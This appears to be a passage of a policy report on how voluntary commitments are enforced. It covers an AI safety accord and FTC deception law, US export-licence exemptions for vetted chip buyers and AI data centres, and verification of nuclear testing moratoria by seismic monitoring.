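The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises the accord partly because it may be enforceable. The companies made their commitments in public, which may allow the FTC to act against any company that breaks them, because the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The agency would have to prove that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It would not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

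False statements about the present are the easiest to challenge. If Marram, the hypothetical lab, told customers that an independent auditor checked its safety controls when it had not hired one, the FTC would have a simple case. If Marram had promised in October to hire an auditor by the end of the year and then failed to find one, it could argue that it had intended to keep the promise. The FTC would have a stronger case if Marram had left the promise on its website after giving up the search, because customers would still be relying on it.

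The accord's wording makes such a case harder. The Cato Institute calls the companies' commitments "explicit and clear", but it also asks who would decide whether a company's internal controls are "robust". Without an answer, the FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls fell short of its promise. The accord also sets out what companies "should" do, which a defence lawyer would call an aspiration.

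A company could also argue that it made the pledge to the president and that nobody bought a chatbot subscription because of it, but courts may not accept this. In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed a suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though Nike had made many of them in press releases and letters rather than advertisements. Nike settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false. California voters have since limited private suits of this kind to people who lost money or property.

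Even a successful FTC case might achieve little at first, because for a first offence the agency usually obtains an order against further deception and can seek large fines only if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. State attorneys general can often seek penalties straight away. But a company can escape most of this law by openly withdrawing its pledge before it changes its behaviour, because customers who know about the withdrawal are no longer misled.

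FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has already opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives, which could reveal a broken promise that no customer would discover. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the government's AI task force, which oversees how the companies carry out the accord. An official in both positions could go easy on companies the administration likes and threaten others. The Cato Institute raises a related concern that the accord does not limit the sanctions the government might use.

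#### The milestones of 3 December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the task force met the six companies, and the White House published dates (CNA, 2026).

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- announce how it will introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways

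By 31 January 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance

These dates help anyone who wants to enforce the accord by making some of its promises easy to check. From 1 January, a journalist or an attorney general can ask each company to name its auditor. If a company falsely claimed to have one, the FTC would have the same kind of simple case as against Marram. The promise about the board committee is weaker, since a company could keep that promise by trying to arrange a meeting, even if it failed.

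The bigger gap is that a company can hire an auditor without ever completing an audit. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive the first report in 2028 and still have met the deadline for hiring. The task force should ask each company to publish its auditor's name, what the auditor will examine and when the report is due. The companies could do this without revealing sensitive details of their models.

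### Ranking the routes

The table lists the most useful route first. A binding decision under competition law ranks highest because the regulator can impose a large fine itself and has to prove only the breach. An undertaking like OpenAI's comes second because an attorney general has to go to court to enforce it, but a judge can order the company to do what it promised. Article 93(3) of the AI Act would rank above such an undertaking if the Act clearly allowed a fine for breaking a commitment.

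| Route | Who can enforce it | Remedy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commitment decision in EU competition law | The European Commission | Fine of up to 10% of turnover, daily penalties, reopening of the case | About eight months for Microsoft, after a lapse of 14 months |
| 2. Written undertaking to an attorney general | The attorney general who received it | Court order to comply | Weeks for an urgent order, possibly years for a full case |
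| 3. Commitment under Article 93(3) of the AI Act | The European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, if Article 101 covers the breach | Unknown; slower if the Commission must first request the measure |
| 4. Public statement, under the law on deception | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in some states, customers who lost money | Usually an order first and fines for breaking it; state penalties can come sooner | Often years; seven for Facebook |
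| 5. A state's public declaration | Other states, if a court has jurisdiction | A judgment that the court cannot itself enforce | 19 months in the Nuclear Tests cases, without a ruling on the tests |

A state's declaration comes last because it is so hard to enforce, but governments may have no better way to bind each other. Companies' promises can usually be made easier to enforce. For example, Marram's regulator could copy the limit of 10^26 operations into a formal decision and make any breach punishable by a fine.

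The fine alone would not be enough. With 36,000 extra chips, Marram could finish a forbidden training run in 72 days, and even the fairly quick proceedings against Microsoft took more than three times as long. The regulator would also need the power to order Marram to stop training at once while it investigates.

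## Inspection by consent: export licence exemptions for vetted buyers

Although a legislature can give Marram's regulator the power to enter the lab's premises, no government has that power over a factory in another country. A government that wants to see what happens to the goods it exports therefore needs the buyer's consent, and the best time to ask is before the buyer has the goods.

The United States asks for this consent through its validated end-user programme. Approved sites in China and India can receive listed American goods without the individual export licences otherwise required. In return, each site's owner promises to use the goods only for permitted purposes and to let American officials check. The programme began with *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), a rule issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers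 export controls.

### Getting on the list

Suppose a factory in Suzhou packages chips and regularly buys American test equipment. The factory can apply for an exemption, or one of its suppliers can apply on its behalf. The application lists the factory's owners, each site that will receive goods, and the goods themselves, identified by export classification number. It also describes how the factory will use the goods and track them.

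The factory must attach to its application a statement on its own letterhead, signed by someone with legal authority to bind it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, the signatory confirms that the factory understands the ban on diverting the goods, will obey the limits on their use, will keep records and will allow on-site reviews. The commitment is unilateral, but the regulation gives it legal weight. Under the text published by the Bureau, everything in the application counts as a continuing statement of fact, so the factory must promptly report any material change.

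A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then considers the factory's record, its compliance with US export controls, its ties to other companies and its consent to reviews. It also considers how well the host government controls exports, and whether officials should visit before approving the site. The committee has 30 days after its members receive the complete application, but this period is paused whenever it asks for more information.

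Admitting a site requires a unanimous vote, but removing one requires only a majority, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. A single department can therefore block a site's admission but not its removal. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule, by contrast, a single member can block the removal of an exemption already in force.

When the bureau proposed the programme in 2006, many commenters worried that a failed application would put a company on an unofficial blacklist. In response, the bureau stated in the final regulation that a refusal creates no new licence requirement and does not make the applicant ineligible for ordinary licences. Other regulators should do the same, because a company that fears punishment for applying has a good reason not to disclose its records.

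If the committee approves the factory, the bureau publishes the factory's name, the approved addresses and the goods each address may receive. The factory may not pass the goods to another of its plants unless that plant is also approved. Sites in China may use the goods only for civil purposes, while sites in India may also use them for military ones.

Vetting assesses a company at one point in time. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was among the first five companies approved for the validated end-user programme, in October 2007. In December 2020 the Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, citing evidence of its dealings with China's military industry. Four years later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List again and, in the same rule, removed companies from the programme.

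### Shipments, reports and visits

A supplier must obtain the factory's certification before making its first shipment. Since January 2013 it has also had to tell the factory in writing which goods it is sending under the programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Authorization Validated End-User Provisions* (2012) says that the notice helps buyers work out which conditions apply to which goods, and that no buyer's non-compliance prompted the change.

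The same rule lets a factory mix identical goods that arrived under different permissions, as long as it tracks the total through ordinary stock accounting. That is reasonable for spare parts and chemicals, but it would be a poor way to track advanced AI chips, because an inspector needs to know what happened to each chip.

Companies that re-export goods from a third country to an approved site must report the quantities and values to the bureau by 15 February each year. The bureau often requires the sites to report how they use the goods. Most of this evidence comes from parties that profit from the trade, although a supplier's figures can at least reveal when a buyer reports receiving less than the supplier sent.

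On-site reviews are the main independent check, but the documents differ on what they cover. The regulation requires the factory to allow a review of records, including an on-site review of the certifications and shipment reports. In its signed letter, the factory also agrees to visits to verify that it is complying with its conditions, and the bureau's FAQs describe inspections of the facilities where the goods are in use. An official who wanted to count machines on the factory floor would have to rely more on the letter than on the regulation. Listing the rooms, equipment and records in both the letter and the regulation would be safer.

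One commenter on the 2006 proposal asked the bureau to limit visits to three a year and give 14 days' notice. The bureau replied in the 2007 rule that it would keep considering the idea, but the regulation still included neither condition when the bureau amended it in October 2023. Without them, inspectors can visit more often, but it is unclear how long a factory can postpone a visit before the delay counts as a refusal.

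An authorisation has no expiry date, but the government may withdraw it at any time "as circumstances warrant". The bureau can also revise, suspend or revoke it, in whole or in part. Keeping the promise is therefore a condition of staying on the list, but it gives the factory no right to stay.

### Where inspection fails

A host government can block an inspection even if the owner consents. The United States and China reached an understanding on visits in 2004, and China insists on a statement from its Ministry of Commerce before an American official can check how a buyer is using licensed goods. Goods sent under the validated end-user programme need no licence, so they need no such statement. Some commenters on the 2006 proposal predicted that the ministry would refuse visits to approved sites. The bureau answered that it would encourage China to cooperate and that the United States alone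 decided on American exports, but that authority did not give inspectors access to sites in China.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the programme in 2008 because the two governments had no agreement on reviewing the approved sites. Officials did visit some sites in the first three years, according to the bureau's FAQs, but they had no dependable right of access.

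GAO had already examined checks on ordinary licences in *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used* (2004). Over three years, the Commerce Department had approved about 7,700 licences for countries of concern and completed checks on 428 of them, or roughly 6%. During these checks, officials frequently did not check whether the buyer was meeting the licence conditions, and often lacked the technical training to judge. Some buyers did not know the conditions. The signed certification and the shipment notices largely solve this last problem for validated end-users, but do not address the shortage of trained inspectors. In 2024 the bureau still had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad.

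Pressure on the buyer can sometimes change the host government's behaviour. In February 2022 the bureau put 33 Chinese companies and institutions on its Unverified List because it had been unable to check them. In October it announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the bureau would start the process of adding the buyer to that list. After another 60 days it could move the buyer to the much harsher Entity List. By December China had allowed enough checks for the bureau to take about two dozen names off the Unverified List. Russia had not, and the bureau moved several Russian companies to the Entity List. The deadlines evidently worked better on China, which wanted the trade to continue.

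Inspectors who only count servers and read their labels can also be deceived. In one US case, prosecutors allege that smugglers used hair dryers to peel the serial-number labels off servers containing Nvidia chips, stuck the labels onto dummies, and sent the real servers on to China (finanzen.at's *Neue US-Hürden für KI-Chips* (2026)). Switching the machines on and reading the identifiers stored in the chips would be a much better test.

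Inspectors should visit more often when the buyer can move the goods easily. A large chipmaking machine takes weeks to dismantle and reinstall, so an annual visit has a fair chance of revealing that it is gone, but a buyer can remove a server by van the day after an inspection.

### Extending the programme to AI data centres

In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened its Validated End User programme to data centres in countries where advanced AI chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a separate version of the programme for these data centres, with its own terms. The aim was to supply trustworthy operators faster while protecting the chips. According to the bureau's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), the change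 was meant to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity.

Counting the chips in a data centre does not show what they have been used to compute. Suppose an operator in the Gulf imports 10,000 chips and promises not to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese military companies. It could rent half of the chips to such a company through an intermediary, and an inspector would still find all 10,000 in their racks. Marram's regulator would have the same difficulty detecting a breach.

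The new terms therefore dealt with customers and access as well as equipment. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* describes what the government could require from an applicant:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prohibited the applicant from providing it
- the physical security of the site and the rules on who could log in to its systems
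- plans for cybersecurity, for recording and monitoring activity, and for controlling technology
- the design of the network and the companies that serviced it
- any dealings with parties on US sanctions and export blacklists

Once approved, the operator had to report every six months on its chip inventory, how it was using the chips' computing power, and what each customer was doing with it. The bureau could also cap the computing power the operator supplied to countries or companies of concern. The reports covered the right information, but the operator wrote them, and an operator willing to rent chips to a front company might well have listed it as an ordinary customer. To detect this, inspectors would have needed to compare the customer list with payment records and network traffic logs.

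The other important addition was a requirement that the applicant's national government assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. The assurance might also have to cover the status of that government's own export controls. The earlier programme relied on the factory's consent, and the Chinese government had to be persuaded later. An assurance given in advance is better, particularly if it includes permission for inspections, but if the host government changed its mind, the United States could still do little except stop further exports.

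In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of controls on AI chips, split the data-centre exemption for vetted buyers into two. Broadly, companies from trusted countries could seek "universal" status, which covered sites in most of the world, while others could seek "national" status for a particular country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required applicants to have a record of meeting security standards for large data centres, or a credible plan to do so. Accepting plans helped new operators but gave inspectors less evidence for judging them.

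### The chip factories that lost their status in 2025

In 2023 the Biden administration broadened the programme for a few foreign chipmakers, so that their factories in China could import most American equipment without individual licences. On 29 August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would end this arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three factories from the programme, effective 31 December: one owned by Samsung, one owned by SK Hynix, and one listed as "Intel Semiconductor (Dalian)". SK Hynix also owned the Dalian plant, having bought it from Intel, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC learned separately that its Nanjing factory would lose its status on the same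 date, according to eNCA's *US limits TSMC chipmaking tool shipments to China*.

The government did not allege that any of these companies had broken a promise. The rule states only that the committee "determined to remove" them. The policy reasons are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), which calls the programme a "Biden-era loophole" and argues that it put American companies at a disadvantage because no US-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege.

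A committee of four departments had to grant the exemption by unanimous vote, so "loophole" is a strange word for it. But the concern behind the word was serious, because a standing exemption let the companies expand and modernise factories in China without seeking further permission. The bureau said it would license equipment to keep the existing factories running, but not to increase their capacity or upgrade their technology.

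The committee could first have limited the list entries to spare parts and replacement machines, since the regulation allows it to revise an authorisation in part. That would have relied on the companies to distinguish a replacement from an expansion. Officials may have preferred to judge that themselves, but the on-site reviews existed to test that kind of claim.

The companies had 120 days from publication to obtain licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 1,000 more applications a year, which it estimated would take 495 hours of work, or about half an hour each. The estimate covered the paperwork but not the wait for a decision, which is usually the bigger burden for a factory that needs a part. The government made the change without inviting public comment, because export control rules are exempt from that requirement.

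The government avoided most of those applications by issuing annual licences. Samsung and SK Hynix received approval for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC said its licence allowed suppliers to send controlled goods to Nanjing without obtaining their own licences, as quoted in Cao (2025), *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*. The factories kept much of the convenience of the old status for that year, but their approval was no longer permanent.

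In November 2026 Washington was holding back approval for American equipment that SK Hynix needed in Dalian, according to *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026). The delay threatened the company's plan to build memory-chip factories in New York before a tax incentive expired at the end of the year. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) puts the planned investment at about $45 billion for two factories.

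Annual licences force the government to reconsider the exemption regularly, which is an advantage over a status with no end date. They also let it use each renewal to bargain over unrelated matters, a danger that Coglianese and colleagues see in waivers generally. And a company that kept its promises and still lost its status has less reason to accept intrusive inspections next time. An authority can reduce this problem by stating in advance that it will suspend an exemption at once for a breach, but give a compliant holder a year or more to adjust to a change of policy. Four months is short notice for a factory that may order equipment more than a year ahead.

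### The conditions on selling AI chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers. The chips would pass through the United States for inspection and a 25% duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Sellers still need a licence, so this is not an exemption, but the bureau will consider applications for such chips case by case if the seller and buyer meet certain conditions. In the text filed with the Federal Register, these conditions differ considerably in the evidence they need.

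| Condition | Where the evidence is | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of every shipment before it leaves the United States | A laboratory on American soil | Easy |
| Sales to China and Macau of no more than 50% of the amount of that product sold for use in the United States | The seller's accounts and customs records | Fairly easy |
| No delay to American customers' orders beyond normal lead times | The seller's order book | Moderate |
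| No diversion of chip-factory capacity from products for American users | The seller's and manufacturer's production plans | Hard, because it depends on what they would otherwise have made |
| Screening by the buyer to stop unauthorised remote use | The buyer's records in China | Hard |

Testing chips in the United States avoids the need for the host government's consent, because officials can hold a shipment that fails. The tests show whether the chips are the permitted model, but not who will use them.

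The volume limit is also well suited to verification. If a company had sold 400,000 units of a chip for use in the United States, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. When American customers switch to a newer chip, the allowance for the old one stops growing. A seller could cheat by counting chips that its American customers later installed abroad, so officials should check where the chips were installed as well as who bought them.

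The screening condition does the most to prevent misuse and is the hardest to enforce. It requires the Chinese buyer to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, but the buyer is best placed to detect a breach and may also be the one committing it. An American inspector would again need China's cooperation. The bureau could refuse further licences to a buyer that withheld its customer records, but the buyer would keep the chips it already had.

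### What remains after November 2026

The last 18 months were uncertain for the data-centre version of the programme. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Pillsbury notes that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore a rule that was still in the regulations. In July 2026 the eCFR's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* still listed the data-centre guidelines.

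The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November. It also abolished the data-centre version of the vetted-buyer programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The older programme for sites in China and India appears to survive, since the law firm does not list it among the removals, but no foreign-owned chip factory in China still benefits from it.

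Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, also supplies computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026)). Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre provides computing equivalent to more than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies that are headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or have a parent company there. Data centres that were already above this threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

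The rule moves much of the checking from government inspectors to sellers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller is expected to keep records of how the data centre screens its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. There are many sellers and they know their customers, which helps with the shortage of inspectors. But they also want the sale, and the rule gives them no right to enter a data centre after delivery.

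The control still applies if the data centre later takes on Chinese customers, but it can be enforced only if someone notices. The abolished version would have required an approved operator to send the US government a customer list every six months and admit inspectors who could check it. The bureau can recover much of this oversight by attaching the same duties to the licences it now issues. It has kept one form of advance vetting for the United Arab Emirates, where sales involving only preapproved companies do not need the new licence.

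## Detecting a broken promise from outside: nuclear testing moratoria

Outsiders can detect a large Chinese nuclear explosion without China's cooperation, because it shakes the ground in neighbouring countries, but an American inspector needs that cooperation to see how a Chinese buyer uses its chips.

A moratorium on nuclear testing is a promise, and governments have based waivers on such promises. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, based its waiver for India on India's moratorium.

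### The halt of 1958–1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both kept testing until talks on a ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union had resumed by then and tested twice more in early November. After that, all three stopped for almost three years.

No treaty bound the countries that had halted testing. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and two days later it did. By early November it had carried out nearly 60 tests, including the largest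 nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion.

These tests were easy to detect because the Soviet Union had announced them and held most of them in the atmosphere. But the announcement surprised Washington, even though so many tests must have taken months to prepare. Outside monitoring can show that a state has broken its promise without giving much warning beforehand.

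Underground tests were harder to detect. In 1958, experts from both sides estimated that about 170 stations on land could identify explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. American scientists soon concluded that the estimate was too optimistic. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025), Kennedy's later talks with Moscow failed because the two sides could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that left underground testing legal.

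### American seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev began a new Soviet moratorium on 6 August 1985 and extended it several times. The Reagan administration refused to join, partly because it doubted that it could verify a ban.

A private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, tried to answer that objection. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American seismologists had the first one running by July. The stations stood roughly 200 kilometres from the site, close enough to record much weaker signals than stations abroad could. Their recordings also showed that the region's hard rock carried high-frequency waves well, which made small explosions easier to detect.

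The Soviet Union ended its moratorium in February 1987, after the United States had continued testing. It then required the Americans to switch off their instruments near the test site during Soviet tests. Seismometers in Norway, much farther away, kept recording. Nearby sensors are more sensitive, but the host country can have them switched off.

### The halts since the 1990s

The Soviet Union held its last test on 24 October 1990 and declared another moratorium a year later, under pressure from a protest movement in Kazakhstan. The US Congress imposed a moratorium by law in 1992. France and China last tested in 1996, and India and Pakistan in 1998. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017 and promised in 2018 to stop. By 2022 the CTBTO, which monitors nuclear testing, was worried enough to ask North Korea to renew that promise (CTBTO, 2022).

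In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would turn these separate promises into a common legal duty. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Signatories still have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. But the CTBTO cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force, so for now it has to rely on its sensors.

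### How seismologists identify an explosion

1. **The signal.** An underground explosion squeezes the surrounding rock and sends out compressional waves, which travel at about 8 kilometres a second over regional distances. Slower shear waves and surface waves follow.

2. **Detection.** The ground is never still, so a computer compares the average strength of the signal over a short period with the average over a longer one. If the ratio passes a set threshold, the computer records an arrival. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains that many stations use arrays, groups of sensors whose readings a computer adds together. Real signals reinforce one another and much of the noise cancels out, so 16 sensors can pick up a signal up to four times weaker than one sensor can.

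3. **Location.** Suppose a station is 720 kilometres from an explosion. The compressional waves arrive after 90 seconds and the shear waves, at 4.5 kilometres a second, after 160. The 70-second gap gives the distance, and an array can also estimate the direction. Analysts then look for a single place and time that fit the arrivals at several stations. With only one station, the location can be badly wrong.

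4. **Explosion or earthquake.** An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from two blocks of rock sliding past each other. Explosions therefore tend to produce strong compressional waves and weak shear and surface waves. Depth also helps, because nobody can bury a bomb 20 kilometres down. These comparisons get less reliable as the event gets smaller and the weaker waves sink into the noise.

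5. **Nuclear or chemical.** Seismic waves cannot settle this. The best proof is radioactive gas, especially xenon, that leaks from the site and drifts to a detector. A well-sealed test may leak too little to find.

Seismologists used such methods to monitor China before the treaty existed. NORSAR's *The Lop Nor nuclear explosions of 10 June and 7 October 1994* (1994) describes the Norwegian seismology centre's observations of two Chinese tests.

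### What the network can miss

The CTBTO's network will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 were certified by February 2026. It has seismic stations and sensors for underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. It detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. Floyd (2026) says in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that it can detect nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima explosion.

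A common rule of thumb for explosions in hard rock relates this yield to seismic magnitude:

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For 500 tonnes (0.5 kilotons), the formula gives a magnitude of about 4.2. This is close to the threshold Kitov found in the CTBTO's catalogue for the region around Lop Nur, China's test site. The catalogue is complete only above about magnitude 4 and misses many real events below that.

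Seismologists can detect smaller explosions at sites where they have recorded earlier events. They search new recordings for the pattern left by an earlier event, which can work even when the signal is too weak to trigger an ordinary detector. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report that this method might reveal explosions of a few tonnes at known test sites. It works poorly at a new site, where there are no earlier recordings to match.

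A state can also muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Much of the energy then heats and compresses the air in the cavity instead of shaking the rock. The largest reduction on record was in a salt dome, where a test looked 70 times smaller. Liang reports that the US National Academy of Sciences expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov puts the factor at about 5 to 10 for a long tunnel, which is easier to dig than a sphere.

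Muffling by a factor of 20 would in theory let a state hide a test of nearly 10 kilotons, but the cavity would be hard to dig in secret. Kitov estimates that a 1-kiloton test needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius, with a volume of about 33,500 cubic metres. A 10-kiloton test would need ten times that volume, and the state would have to remove the rock without satellites detecting it. Gas could still escape through cracks, and the state could not be sure beforehand how well the muffling would work.

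How much the gap matters depends on what a state could learn from tests small enough to hide. The Arms Control Association reprints an assessment that the National Academy of Sciences made in 2002. For states with long testing experience, it comes to roughly this:

| Yield | Could the state hide it? | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 tonnes | Probably | Whether a weapon is safe in an accident; whether a very small, simple weapon works |
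| 0.1 to 10 tonnes | Probably | Whether a simple weapon of about 100 tonnes works |
| 10 tonnes to 1–2 kilotons | In some circumstances | Whether a compact weapon works; part of the design of a hydrogen bomb's first stage |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Probably not | How to build some new low-yield hydrogen bombs |
| Over 20 kilotons | No | How to build new high-yield hydrogen bombs |

The third row is the most worrying, because tests of that size have real military value. But a weapons programme would probably need several. If each test had a 20% chance of being detected, a state that conducted ten would have an 89% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), assuming the chances were independent. Outside monitoring is therefore much better at discouraging a testing programme than at ruling out a single small test.

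### The dispute over 22 June 2020

In late October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said these tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, reports that President Putin ordered his military to develop options for resuming tests, while his spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States tested. China said it would keep its moratorium and urged the United States to do the same.

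On 6 February 2026, DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' moratoria (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He accused China of holding a muffled test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing.

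The same day, Floyd said that the CTBTO's network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. They were far below the 500-tonne level, so the data could not establish their cause.

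Floyd's statements are compatible, but the first was easy to misread. If the alleged explosion was too small for the network to identify, the lack of any signal consistent with a test does not mean that no test took place.

Independent experts could not settle the matter either. NORSAR found strong compressional waves, which fit an explosion, but its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the signal was weak and came from a single station (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). An earthquake remained possible. The location is also in doubt. Yeaw placed the event at Lop Nur, but the CTBTO's coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from the former test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,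 found that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the charge.

The American account is physically plausible. By the rule of thumb above, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 5 tonnes. If the explosion was muffled by a factor of 20 to 40, its yield would have been 100 to 200 tonnes, which is large enough to be useful. But a small chemical blast or a minor earthquake could produce a similar signal. The United States may have secret evidence, though The Tribune points out that the April 2025 American report on arms control compliance did not list the event. The United States also had a motive to find a Chinese violation, since Trump had already announced American tests. The public evidence justifies suspicion of China but not a finding that it broke its promise.

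Closer sensors might have settled the question. According to Newsday, Yeaw said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. The refusal looks suspicious, but secretive militaries refuse such requests even when they have nothing to hide. If the charge is false, the refusal also hurts China by leaving it no good way to prove its innocence.

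The dispute has since weakened the other moratoria. In February, Yeaw indicated that the United States was ready to conduct low-yield tests (AFP, *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges*, 2026). *The CTBT at 30* (Kimball, 2026) describes an internal US planning document under which Trump's order would be carried out by the end of 2028. In November 2026, the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, and that Russia would respond in proportion to any test (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional*, 2026). An accusation that nobody can confirm or refute may be enough to end a promise that three countries have kept, at least openly, for decades.

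The United States is also trying to improve detection. At the end of September it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Recordings of such blasts should help seismologists recognise a real nuclear test. But the experiments can also create new suspicions, and Rusten notes that Russia and others questioned similar American ones in 2023 and 2024.

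### What counts as a nuclear test

Part of the dispute is over what the promise means. The test-ban treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion but does not define one. The United States reads it as a "zero-yield" ban, meaning that no test may produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Under that reading, a laboratory may blow up plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as any chain reaction dies out, but it may not run a hydronuclear test, in which the reaction briefly sustains itself, even one that releases less energy than a few kilograms of TNT.

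What counts as a nuclear weapons test has changed before. During the 1958–1961 halt in testing, the Los Alamos laboratory ran dozens of hydronuclear experiments, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive. Eisenhower's administration did not consider them weapons tests. Under the current American definition, any of these experiments that produced a self-sustaining chain reaction would break the moratorium.

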